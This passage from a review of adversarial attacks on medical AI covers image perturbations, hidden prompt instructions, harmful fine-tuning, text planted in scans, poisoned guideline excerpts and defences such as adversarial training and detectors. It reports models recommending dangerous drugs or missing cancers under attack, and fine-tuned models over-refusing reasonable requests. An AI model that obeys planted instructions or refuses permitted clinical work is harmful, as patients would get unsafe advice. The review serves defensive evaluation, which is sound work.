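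That is a good reason to report more than one number, but their data support it only weakly. When they made the permitted change 16 times larger, the success rate of black-box attacks on convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%, and that of white-box attacks on transformers stayed between 99.5% and 100%. In other tests, larger changes clearly did more damage. In the kidney-cancer test, the share of changed predictions rose from 14% to 64% for the ResNet, and Wang's team found that the accuracy of all seven of their models fell steadily as they raised the limit on the size of the change.

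The most likely explanation is that many answers were wrong before the attack began. Curl and colleagues had not trained their networks on medical images, and they report no accuracy for unaltered ones. If a network can't do the task, its error rate will hardly depend on the strength of the attack. The study's success rate is therefore misleading, because it probably counts errors the attack did not cause.

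To interpret an attack's success rate, a manufacturer needs the model's accuracy on the same images before the attack, the limit on the size of the change, and some evidence of how visible the change is, preferably from clinicians. More similarity scores add little. In Curl's data, one standard score ranked the attacks in the same order as the size of the change, but reversed.

### How often ordinary image faults cause errors

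A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the limit. It gives no idea how often such a change would turn up by itself. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that for most medical uses this second quantity is the more practical one. Their measure is

R(x, γ) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y], with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the image, y its correct label and f the model. δ is a random change drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and γ limits its size. R is the probability that the model still gives the correct label. The tester estimates R by drawing many values of δ and counting how often the label is correct, whereas an attacker searches for the single worst δ.

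Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNets that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The smaller network classified 90.7% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66.0% when the images were out of focus, 62.8% under one of two brightness changes and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but did almost no better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

These figures apply only when the fault is present, so calculating a laboratory's overall error rate also requires knowing how often the fault occurs. If one image in fifty had motion blur of this kind and the rest were clean, the smaller network's overall error rate would rise modestly, from 9.3% to about 10.3%. A manufacturer can use that figure when estimating the probability of harm, but it depends on whether the tester chose realistic amounts of blur, because the same model would score better with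 gentler blur.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Random changes of one grey level per pixel hardly affected the output of the linear model from the previous section, so its probabilistic robustness to that kind of noise is practically 100%. Yet a coordinated change of the same size reversed its answer.

A model might withstand every possible change of one grey level and still fail on a blurred film, because blur changes some pixels by dozens of grey levels. These larger changes occur mostly at sharp edges, such as the fine line that marks the border of a collapsed lung.

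Zhang and colleagues are right about poor focus and ageing equipment, but the measure can't replace a security test, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. They ran no worst-case attack on their two networks, so it is unclear how much the two measures would differ on a real medical model. A manufacturer needs both, and shouldn't use a good score on one to excuse a bad score on the other.

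### From an array in memory to a file in the archive

Most of these experiments altered data that a program had already loaded, just before it was fed to the model. In a hospital, someone would have to alter a file or a signal, and the change would have to survive whatever happened to that file or signal before it reached the model.

Rounding can erase the smallest changes. A shift of 0.0015, about 0.4 of a grey level, disappears when the image is saved in 8-bit form, which would apply to many tissue slides. Rounding matters less for images with finer steps, such as the 16-bit mammograms in Zhou's study, where the same shift covers about 98 steps. An attacker who changes the full-size film also has to allow for the shrinking that follows. Attacks are still possible, and the ECG results with added noise suggest that some altered inputs can still mislead a model after a fair amount of disturbance.

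Access is probably the larger problem for an attacker. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han's team acknowledged that an attack on a real device would require direct access to it, which is unlikely in practice. Ono (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, addressed this by building a signal generator that feeds the disturbance into the sensor's readings, so the software receives the altered trace as it would any other recording. Finlayson's team pointed out that someone could attach an adversarial patch to a camera lens, before any image file exists. They add that medical systems may be easier to attack physically than self-driving cars, because hospitals take images from standard positions with standard exposure, so an attack doesn't have to work from every angle and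 in every light.

The test data are a further weakness. Zhou's team had 438 test mammograms from a single centre, and Han's had about 850 test traces, of which only about 75 would have shown atrial fibrillation. Curl's and Zhang's teams used MedMNIST, a benchmark whose standard images are 28 pixels square. Enlarging such an image to fit a network adds no detail. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, because small images lose fine structures that a diagnosis may depend on, but they also give an attacker fewer pixels across which small changes can add up.

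Nearly all the figures above are for classifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found that radiology segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours, are also vulnerable. A success rate is a poor measure for these models because they don't produce a single answer that an attack could reverse. A tester would have to measure how much of the outline moved and whether the error would change treatment.

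None of the teams whose accuracy figures appear here attacked a commercial product. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues name two commercial products for tissue slides, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, and presume from public information that both use convolutional networks, but they tested neither. A research model's failure rate can't be assumed to apply to a cleared device with different training data, its own image processing and a threshold tuned by the manufacturer. However, the manufacturer has the full access that a white-box attack requires, so it could run the same attacks on its own model, using files that have first passed through a real picture archive.

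## How easily are models that read clinical text and patient records misled?

Language models that read clinical text are easy to mislead, often with a single plain sentence. Chat models have recommended dangerous drugs in most attempts when given planted instructions, and have confidently explained an invented detail in a case description about two times in three. An attacker can do this without gradients or a copy of the model. Models that turn a patient's measurements into a risk score are harder to manipulate unnoticed, because they read dozens of values instead of tens of thousands. All of these models can also fail without an attack, for instance when a laboratory value arrives in the wrong unit.

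### Codes and risk scores

Hospitals were using models to label text long before chatbots. A diagnosis-coding model, for example, reads a discharge summary and assigns the codes that go on the bill. Suppose a very simple one starts from a score of −2.5 for the pneumothorax code, adds 3 if it finds the word "pneumothorax" and adds 1.5 for "chest drain". A summary containing both terms scores 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the code applies. If someone misspells "pneumothorax", the model doesn't recognise the word, so the score drops to −1 and the probability to 27%. Replacing the word with "collapsed lung" would have the same effect if the model never learned that phrase.

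Newer text models depend less on single words because they also use the surrounding sentences. Repetition also makes models harder to mislead, since an attacker has to make changes in five places if a summary mentions a finding five times.

Suppose a model predicts death or deterioration from 20 vital signs and laboratory values, each expressed in standard deviations and given a weight of 0.3 or −0.3. The attack on the linear X-ray model shifted the logit by 3.94 by moving each pixel one grey level. To produce the same shift here, an attacker would have to move all 20 measurements by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For systolic blood pressure, that is about 13 mmHg if the standard deviation is 20. The nurse who took the reading might spot the change, but a doctor who sees only the chart probably wouldn't.

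An attacker would do best to change the few measurements that most affect the score, and these differ from model to model. Many risk models for tabular data are built from decision trees, which split patients at cut-offs. If a tree splits at a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L, changing a result from 2.1 to 1.9 sends the patient down another branch, while changing it from 6 to 4 makes no difference at that split. The score is flat between cut-offs, so the attacker can't use its gradient and has to try different values and watch the output. Deleting a result can also change the score, because doctors tend to order a lactate test for patients they are worried about, and a model may have learned to associate having a result with higher risk.

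A manufacturer can find out which measurements its model is sensitive to by changing one value at a time in its own test records. This also shows where a typing error would do the most damage, so the test is useful even if no one attacks the model.

### Instructions the user cannot see

An attacker can do more with language models, because they also write a justification for the wrong answer. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on summaries of real discharge notes from an American hospital's intensive care units. The models had to decide whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe and which tests to order.

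The first attack added a hidden harmful instruction to each question. This could happen if a clinic used a third-party app with built-in prompts that users never see. In the second, the team fine-tuned the models on 1,000 notes paired with harmful answers, then asked ordinary questions about 200 other notes. The table shows how often three of the models gave each answer. The dangerous drug pair was ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding.

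| Model and condition | Recommended the vaccine | Suggested the dangerous drug pair | Ordered an ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 88.1% | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, hidden instruction | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, harmful fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, no attack | 99.5% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, hidden instruction | 2.5% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, harmful fine-tuning | 12.9% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
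| PMC-Llama 13B, no attack | 36.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, hidden instruction | 11.9% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, harmful fine-tuning | 2.5% | 74.1% | 84.6% |

Yang and colleagues found that PMC-Llama, a small model trained on medical papers, appeared robust against hidden instructions only because it was poor at following any instructions. The attacked models gave some advice that was dangerous for the particular patient, recommending ibuprofen to people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

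The vaccine results need careful interpretation because the models disagreed widely even without an attack. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%. Fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on harmless answers raised its rate to 87%. Switching models could therefore change a hospital's vaccine advice as much as an attack would.

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no more robust than older ones, which is broadly right for the models they tested, but their results are uneven. The hidden instruction produced the dangerous drug pair in 81% of GPT-4's answers and 61% of GPT-4o's, so the newer model did somewhat better on that task. Yang and colleagues also describe Llama-3.3 70B as more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, yet the pair appeared in 97% of the smallest Llama-2's answers, more often than in Llama-3.3's.

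The poisoned versions of GPT-4o still did well on medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues call the differences from cleanly trained versions negligible, and most were small, but the version poisoned on the prescribing task scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, while the clean one scored 67.7%. Chance doesn't easily explain a gap of that size. A manufacturer might notice the drop without learning that the model now combines ibuprofen with warfarin. A direct test of prescribing would show this, because the poisoning had no trigger and the harmful answers came up in response to ordinary questions.

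The attack also took a lot of poison. Harmful recommendations became more frequent as the share of harmful training examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Someone who controls three-quarters of the fine-tuning data more or less owns the model. The result therefore fits a criminal who publishes a tampered model for others to download better than an insider who slips a few bad records into a hospital's dataset. (Poisoning of pre-training data, where an attacker controls only a sliver of the text, is a separate problem.)

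Yang and colleagues tried rewording each question before the model saw it. Rewording by GPT-4o lowered GPT-4o's average attack success rate by 33% for hidden instructions and 43% for harmful fine-tuning, but Llama-3.3's by only 6% and 17%. If the attacker had also fine-tuned on reworded questions, the benefit shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 try to tell harmful answers from clean ones, but reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would be right about half the time in a balanced test, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 flagged almost none of the harmful answers.

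### Chatbots that advise patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged conversations between a patient and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to steer a diabetic patient towards red ginseng; in another, a pregnant woman with nausea towards thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects. Each conversation had six turns. The attack came in the third, the model gave its main recommendation in the fourth, and the sixth showed whether the bad advice persisted.

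In the milder scenarios, the planted text used the patient's details to make the product sound suitable. In most of the dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses and guidelines. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the same models gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108 conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe recommendation every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it 30 times out of 36. The bad advice was still present at the sixth turn in 75 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku had dropped it by then in more than half of the conversations where the attack had succeeded, which suggests that a follow-up question about safety can sometimes lead a model to withdraw unsafe advice.

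Two of the published figures appear to be swapped. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level of harm and 42 of 45 at the next. But they list five scenarios at the highest level, and running each three times on three models makes 45 conversations. The success rate for the most dangerous advice should therefore be 93.3%, not 91.7%, which barely changes the conclusion.

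In October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. The attack can therefore work on stronger models, but five attempts per model are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. Even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate of only about 50%.

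The test on the larger models assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrites the message before it reaches the model. Such code could presumably rewrite the model's reply too, so even a robust model would not protect the patient. Yang's hidden instruction has a similar weakness, because whoever writes an app's prompts already controls the app. Both studies show that models follow harmful instructions that appear to come from a legitimate user or operator, but the remedy is largely ordinary software security. An attacker who controls only the material a model reads is a harder case for the model.

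### Writing inside the picture

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether planted instructions could mislead models that read both images and text. They collected CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They tried to make each model report that the organ was healthy by placing an instruction in the text sent with the image, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Some of the writing was large and clear, some was tiny, and some had so little contrast that a person would probably overlook it.

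Hospitals often receive images from outside, for example on a disc from another clinic. An attacker who tampered with the disc would need no access to the model or the hospital's computers.

| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
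| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rates in the last column are lower than they would be under the definition Han's and Zhou's teams used for heart traces and mammograms. Clusmann and colleagues subtract the misses without an attack from the misses under attack and report the difference as a share of all images. GPT-4o found 78% of the cancers without an attack, and the attack lowered that by 67 percentage points. If GPT-4o still missed the cancers it had missed before, the attack hid about 86% of those it would otherwise have found.

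Hiding the instructions in low-contrast text was about as harmful as writing them clearly for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it lowered Claude 3 Opus's miss rate from 69% to 14%, below its rate without any attack. Claude 3 Opus presumably couldn't read the faint text. If so, the protection was accidental, and a model with sharper vision would lose it. Instructions in an earlier image were less harmful overall.

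The team also instructed the models to put ethical behaviour first and, separately, had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither measure helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

These were all general-purpose models, and even without an attack they missed between one in six and two in five obvious cancers. Twelve of the 18 images came from public websites, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The study gives good evidence that text in an image can act as an instruction, but its miss rates would not apply to a product built for one kind of scan.

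### False facts that contain no instruction

A false detail can mislead a model without containing any instruction. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

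Six models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, with a mean of 66%. Warning them in the prompt that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the mean to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their single most likely answer instead of varying their wording made no significant difference. The warning reduced the mean rate across all six models by one-third, although a senior author says in Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, that it cut errors "nearly in half".

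These percentages count every elaboration equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to this because an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. They tested five models on orthodontic questions, including 45 items that named something nonexistent, and sorted the answers by severity as well as counting them. For a manufacturer that has to estimate harm, the severity of each error is at least as useful as the overall rate.

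A second study from Omar's group put the falsehood in the reference material instead of the patient's case. Many medical chatbots look up guidelines before they answer, which is supposed to keep them accurate. In the preprint *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a version containing a single harmful or misleading change. Asked to choose the more trustworthy version, the models picked the tampered one in 40.6% of 10,500 choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

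Deletions were especially hard to catch. The models chose the tampered version 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning and 54.9% of the time when it lacked allergy information, but only 11.9% of the time when it was marked as out of date. A reader can see a date on the page but can notice a missing warning only by knowing that it should be there. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two versions as equivalent.

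That breakdown is less reliable than the overall result, because the counts for each kind of tampering add up to 12,002 choices, more than the 10,500 the models made. The results show more clearly that order mattered, since the models chose whichever version came first in 72.7% of cases. They were right 82.3% of the time when the genuine version came first but only 36.7% of the time when it came second. The order of presentation therefore accounted for much of their apparent skill and failure. A manufacturer can easily test for this by asking the same question twice with the order reversed and treating a changed answer as no answer.

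The source of a falsehood also matters. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), a related study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that errors in realistic discharge notes misled models more often than errors in social media posts. Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, Reuters reports 20 models, and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The finding is a concern for hospitals because clinical models have to read discharge notes and mostly have to treat them as accurate.

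### When the user is mistaken

Users can also introduce false premises themselves. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this using 50 pairs of generic and brand names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. They asked five models to write text that treated the two names as different drugs, with one safer than the other. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

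GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but less than half the time. Chen and colleagues call this compliance sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

The models had the knowledge to do better and often did when prompted to. When the prompt included permission to refuse and a reminder to check what the names meant, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. But that reminder is hard to use in practice, because the prompt writer has to guess which fact the user will get wrong.

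Fine-tuning on 300 examples of refusals worked more generally. On cancer drugs that were not among the examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100. But after fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. If a clinical product refused two in five reasonable requests, as Llama3-8B did, its users would probably stop asking, even if it explained its refusals well.

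A manufacturer can try to protect against a third party's attack by keeping instructions separate from documents and checking where the documents came from. Security checks will not stop a user's sincere but mistaken question, because it arrives through the proper channel, so the answer has to correct the mistaken premise. The harm also reaches the patient differently, because an attacker may want a harmful answer, while a confused patient who asks which of two identical drugs is safer wants a correct one.

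Jailbreaking is a different problem. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines it as a user's attempt to get round a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The user acts deliberately, and the victim is often someone else. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested seven models by asking them to write medical disinformation and found substantial weaknesses in all of them. That result matters for public health, but it provides little evidence about whether a hospital's own records could mislead a model that a doctor is using in good faith.

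### Have the rates fallen?

There is no good evidence yet that models have become harder to mislead. The 2026 studies used different tasks from the earlier ones, so a lower percentage may just reflect an easier test. For example, the guideline study's 40.6% failure rate comes from choosing between two texts, so it can't show progress from the 94.4% that Lee's team measured in open conversation.

Models trained to reason step by step did better in the guideline study, choosing correctly 71.2% of the time on average against 57.4% for the rest. This is the closest thing to a trend, but there were only three reasoning models, and a small non-reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 72.8%, higher than two of them. The best of the three, DeepSeek Reasoner, still chose wrongly more than half the time when the tampered version lacked a warning or gave a wrong dose.

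The most recent large test appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, researchers at Mount Sinai gave 20 models instructions that conflicted with patient safety, such as skipping recommended blood tests to save work. Some instructions were presented as urgent or as an order from a superior. The models chose among four actions, and their choice was potentially harmful 16.6% of the time, or 10.1% when the prompt included a short safety reminder.

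The rates look much lower than those of Lee's team, but choosing from a list that includes the safe action is easier than writing free advice. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* adds that all 20 models had openly available parameters, so the result doesn't cover the leading commercial models. It also reports that when the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell in the same category in only 80.4% of groups. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful answers, so a manufacturer can't judge a prompt safe from one good answer.

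A useful test of progress would run the same attacks on old and new versions of the same model, with enough repeats to tell a real difference from chance. Yang's comparison comes closest, but its newest models are from 2024.

### Wrong patient, wrong body part, wrong unit

Many errors in what a model reads occur without an attacker. In Mount Sinai's press release on the 2025 study of invented details, the lead author says that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental". A hospital system can introduce accidental errors in several ways, and they reach the model by the same routes as an attack.

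If two patients' chest X-rays are filed under each other's names, the triage device may read both correctly and still harm someone. The patient with the collapsed lung waits in the routine queue while a healthy patient moves to the front. Accuracy figures will not show the mistake, because both readings were correct. Neither X-ray shows signs of the swap, so catching it requires comparing the X-ray with something else known about the patient, such as an earlier X-ray or a pacemaker that should be visible.

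A wrong body-part tag can keep a chest X-ray from reaching the software, or send the software a knee X-ray. A model trained only to distinguish pneumothorax (collapsed lung) from normal lungs has no output for a knee, so it will return a pneumothorax score for the image unless the manufacturer has added a separate check.

Wrong units do the most damage when the result looks plausible. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in mg/dL, while many European ones use µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. If a normal value of 80 µmol/L is read as 80 mg/dL, a simple range check will catch it, because that level is impossible in a living patient. But if the software instead lowers extreme values to the highest one it accepts, as some systems do, the healthy patient will appear to have severe kidney failure and nobody will get a warning. Errors in body weight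 are harder to catch. If 154 pounds (70 kilograms) is read as 154 kilograms, the value passes the range check because some people do weigh that much, and a dose calculated per kilogram will be 2.2 times too high.

Models that combine images with text may also receive text that belongs to a different picture, such as a liver scan report paired with a photograph of a mole. Results from Clusmann's team suggest that these models can't be relied on to notice such mismatches, including a wrong body-part tag. Before any attack, the four models described the organ in the picture correctly only 59% to 80% of the time. When the prompt asked about the spleen, kidneys or pancreas, all of the models sometimes described those organs even though the image didn't show them.

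Similarly, the models in the guideline study usually rejected an excerpt marked as out of date, but when someone had changed the group of patients it applied to, they chose it about half the time, no better than guessing. Hospitals also mislabel patient groups by accident, for instance by filing a children's dosing table under adult medicine.

How often such errors happen varies between hospitals, depending on how staff enter data and how many systems pass it along. Even if only one film in 2,000 carried the wrong name, a hospital taking 300 films a day would have about one a week. Picture archives usually keep a log of corrected names and tags, which gives a minimum count because it contains only the mistakes that somebody found.

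It is easier to test in advance whether the product detects such errors. A manufacturer can take correct test records, deliberately swap some of the names, tags, units and reports, and count how many of the altered records the product flags. This test is just as useful for language-model products, which ISO's 2026 machine-learning guidance does not cover. The manufacturer should also count how many correct records the product flags, because staff will soon ignore a check that raises a false alarm on one in ten of them.

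## Which defences against manipulated inputs hold up?

Few defences built into a model work against an attacker who knows about them. Adversarial training still helps somewhat against strong attacks, though it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Detectors of altered images have mostly failed against attacks designed to evade them, and mathematical guarantees cover only very small changes. Hospitals can probably gain more by protecting the file before it reaches the model and by having a clinician read the image independently of the model's output.

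### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training searches for parameters that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every image as harmfully as the limit allows:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss L most without changing any pixel by more than ε. The manufacturer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the training images x and their labels y.

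Nobody can find the worst-case change to an image exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image. It then adjusts the model's parameters and attacks the updated model again. With ten steps per attack, training took Mouton and colleagues about ten times as much computing as usual. Their version balances accuracy on attacked images with accuracy on clean ones.

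AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, reduced ordinary models to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The adversarially trained models did much better.

| Images | Guessing | Adversarially trained, clean images | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 11% | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 50% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
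| Retinal scans | 25% | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Organs on CT | 9% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 50% | 74.8% | 64.8% |

These are large improvements on 0%, but a hospital could hardly use a breast ultrasound model that is right 65% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean (unmanipulated) inputs. On bowel-tissue images, the ordinary model scored 88.6%, about 12 percentage points more than the adversarially trained one. On retinal scans, it scored 82.9%, about 10 points more. The smallest loss across the five datasets was about 2 points.

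Another experiment by Mouton and colleagues helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model would classify it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a clinician, the images would look unaltered and the labels wrong. A new network trained on this set still classified 59.2% of the original bowel-tissue images and 81.6% of the original chest X-rays correctly. It could only have learned this from fragile patterns that the alterations had changed to match the new labels, so those patterns carry real diagnostic information. Adversarial training discourages a model from using them.

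That loss of accuracy affects patients every day, whether or not anyone attacks the system. If the triage device lost five percentage points of sensitivity, it would miss about ten more of the 201 films with a pneumothorax in Qure.ai's test.

Adversarially trained models were, however, more accurate on images with blur, noise and other ordinary faults in four of the five datasets. Average accuracy on such images rose from 24.9% to 45.8% for bowel tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans. Zhang and colleagues found that blur seriously reduced performance on the same bowel-tissue collection, so a manufacturer might choose adversarial training for this benefit alone. But Mouton's team didn't compare it with adding blurred and noisy images to the training set, which takes less computation, and they used images only 32 pixels square.

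### A CT study that found no cost

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* reports a much more encouraging result. A model observer is software that judges image quality in place of a person. This one looks for faint objects in CT images so that a hospital can find the lowest radiation dose at which they remain visible.

Before adversarial training, an attack that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded in 52% of attempts on the model's confidence rating and 55% on its location of the object. The attack's success fell to 7% after training on altered images aimed at the rating, and was 13% when training also covered location. The model's agreement with human observers did not change significantly. The gain depended on generating new attacks throughout training, since adding altered images made in advance had not helped.

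The simplicity of the task probably explains much of why adversarial training did not reduce performance on clean images. The images showed a plastic test object, called a phantom, containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, and all came from one scanner. A faint disc on a nearly uniform background may offer few useful but fragile patterns, so ignoring them would have little effect on performance. Human tissue offers many more. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes lower clean performance as the usual result of adversarial training in medical imaging.

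A weak attack better explains the low success rates. A white-box attack with no fixed limit on the size of the change should succeed nearly every time against an undefended model, yet this one worked only about half the time. A crude one-step attack reached 75% on the same rating task. After adversarial training, the one-step attack still peaked at about 60%, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. Those successes show that the supposedly stronger attack missed harmful changes, so 7% almost certainly understates the remaining weakness.

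With changes of up to about 2.5 grey levels, the one-step attack almost never succeeded against the defence. But one-step attacks are a weak test. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that adversarial training stopped such attacks, and that researchers responded with multi-step ones. Running AutoAttack on the CT model with a limit of 4/255 would show how much of the difference from Mouton's results is real.

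### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector tries to reject altered images before anyone acts on the model's answer, without changing the model itself. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes one that adds weak random noise to an image and compares the model's score before and after. The score should stay roughly the same for a genuine image but move back towards the true class for an altered one, because the noise disrupts the attacker's coordinated pattern. The detector repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change exceeds a threshold, which by default is twice the standard deviation of the changes on clean images.

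Across three networks, four attacks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude failed attacks and images that the network had misread before alteration. With all 624 films in the chest X-ray test set included, the detection rate for one network was 86.1%. This slightly understates the detector's performance, because it counts undetected attacks as misses even when they failed to fool the network.

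The false alarms may be the bigger practical problem. A hospital taking 300 films a day would get about nine false alarms a day. If one film in 10,000 were altered, staff would face more than 300 false alarms for each altered film the detector caught.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, although they didn't try one. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to make, but Han's team had already made one for heart traces. The radiology test also favoured the detector, because the iterated attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This leaves many altered images close to the boundary between the two answers, where a little noise easily changes the answer back.

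Earlier detectors have performed poorly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks on ten of them. Five added no robustness once the attacker took them into account, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated or substantially weakened all 13 published defences they examined, although their inventors had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

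Two of those 13 closely resemble the new radiology detector. One compared a model's scores with and without noise, and its original paper reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Tramèr's team reduced that to 0% while fooling the classifier every time. The other combined a noise test with a measure of how easily a further attack could change the answer, and its detection rate also fell to 0%.

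Medical images seem to offer no special protection. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT. Most had an AUC near 100% against standard attacks, but most fell below 80% against an attack designed to make altered images look normal to detectors. No pixel changed by more than 1/256. One detector's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 100% to 0%, meaning it rated the altered films as more normal than the genuine ones. The attackers knew the diagnostic model but not which detector was in use, so an attacker who also knew the detector might do better.

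Some results are more hopeful. *Attack as Defense* (2021) reports that a detector combined with adversarial training cut the success of its inventors' own adaptive attacks from 72% to 0% on small everyday pictures. But the 13 defences had also passed their inventors' own tests. Tramèr's team could weaken but not break one design, made entirely of adversarially trained detectors. Its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, which is slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

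A noise check could still catch an attacker who uses standard tools and doesn't know the check is there. A manufacturer shouldn't count on it for more than that until an independent team has tried hard to defeat it.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

Randomized smoothing replaces the model's single answer with a vote. The software makes many copies of a film, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. Two films that differ only slightly produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a clear majority on one film can't become a minority on the other. Cullen and colleagues give the distance over which this holds:

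r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

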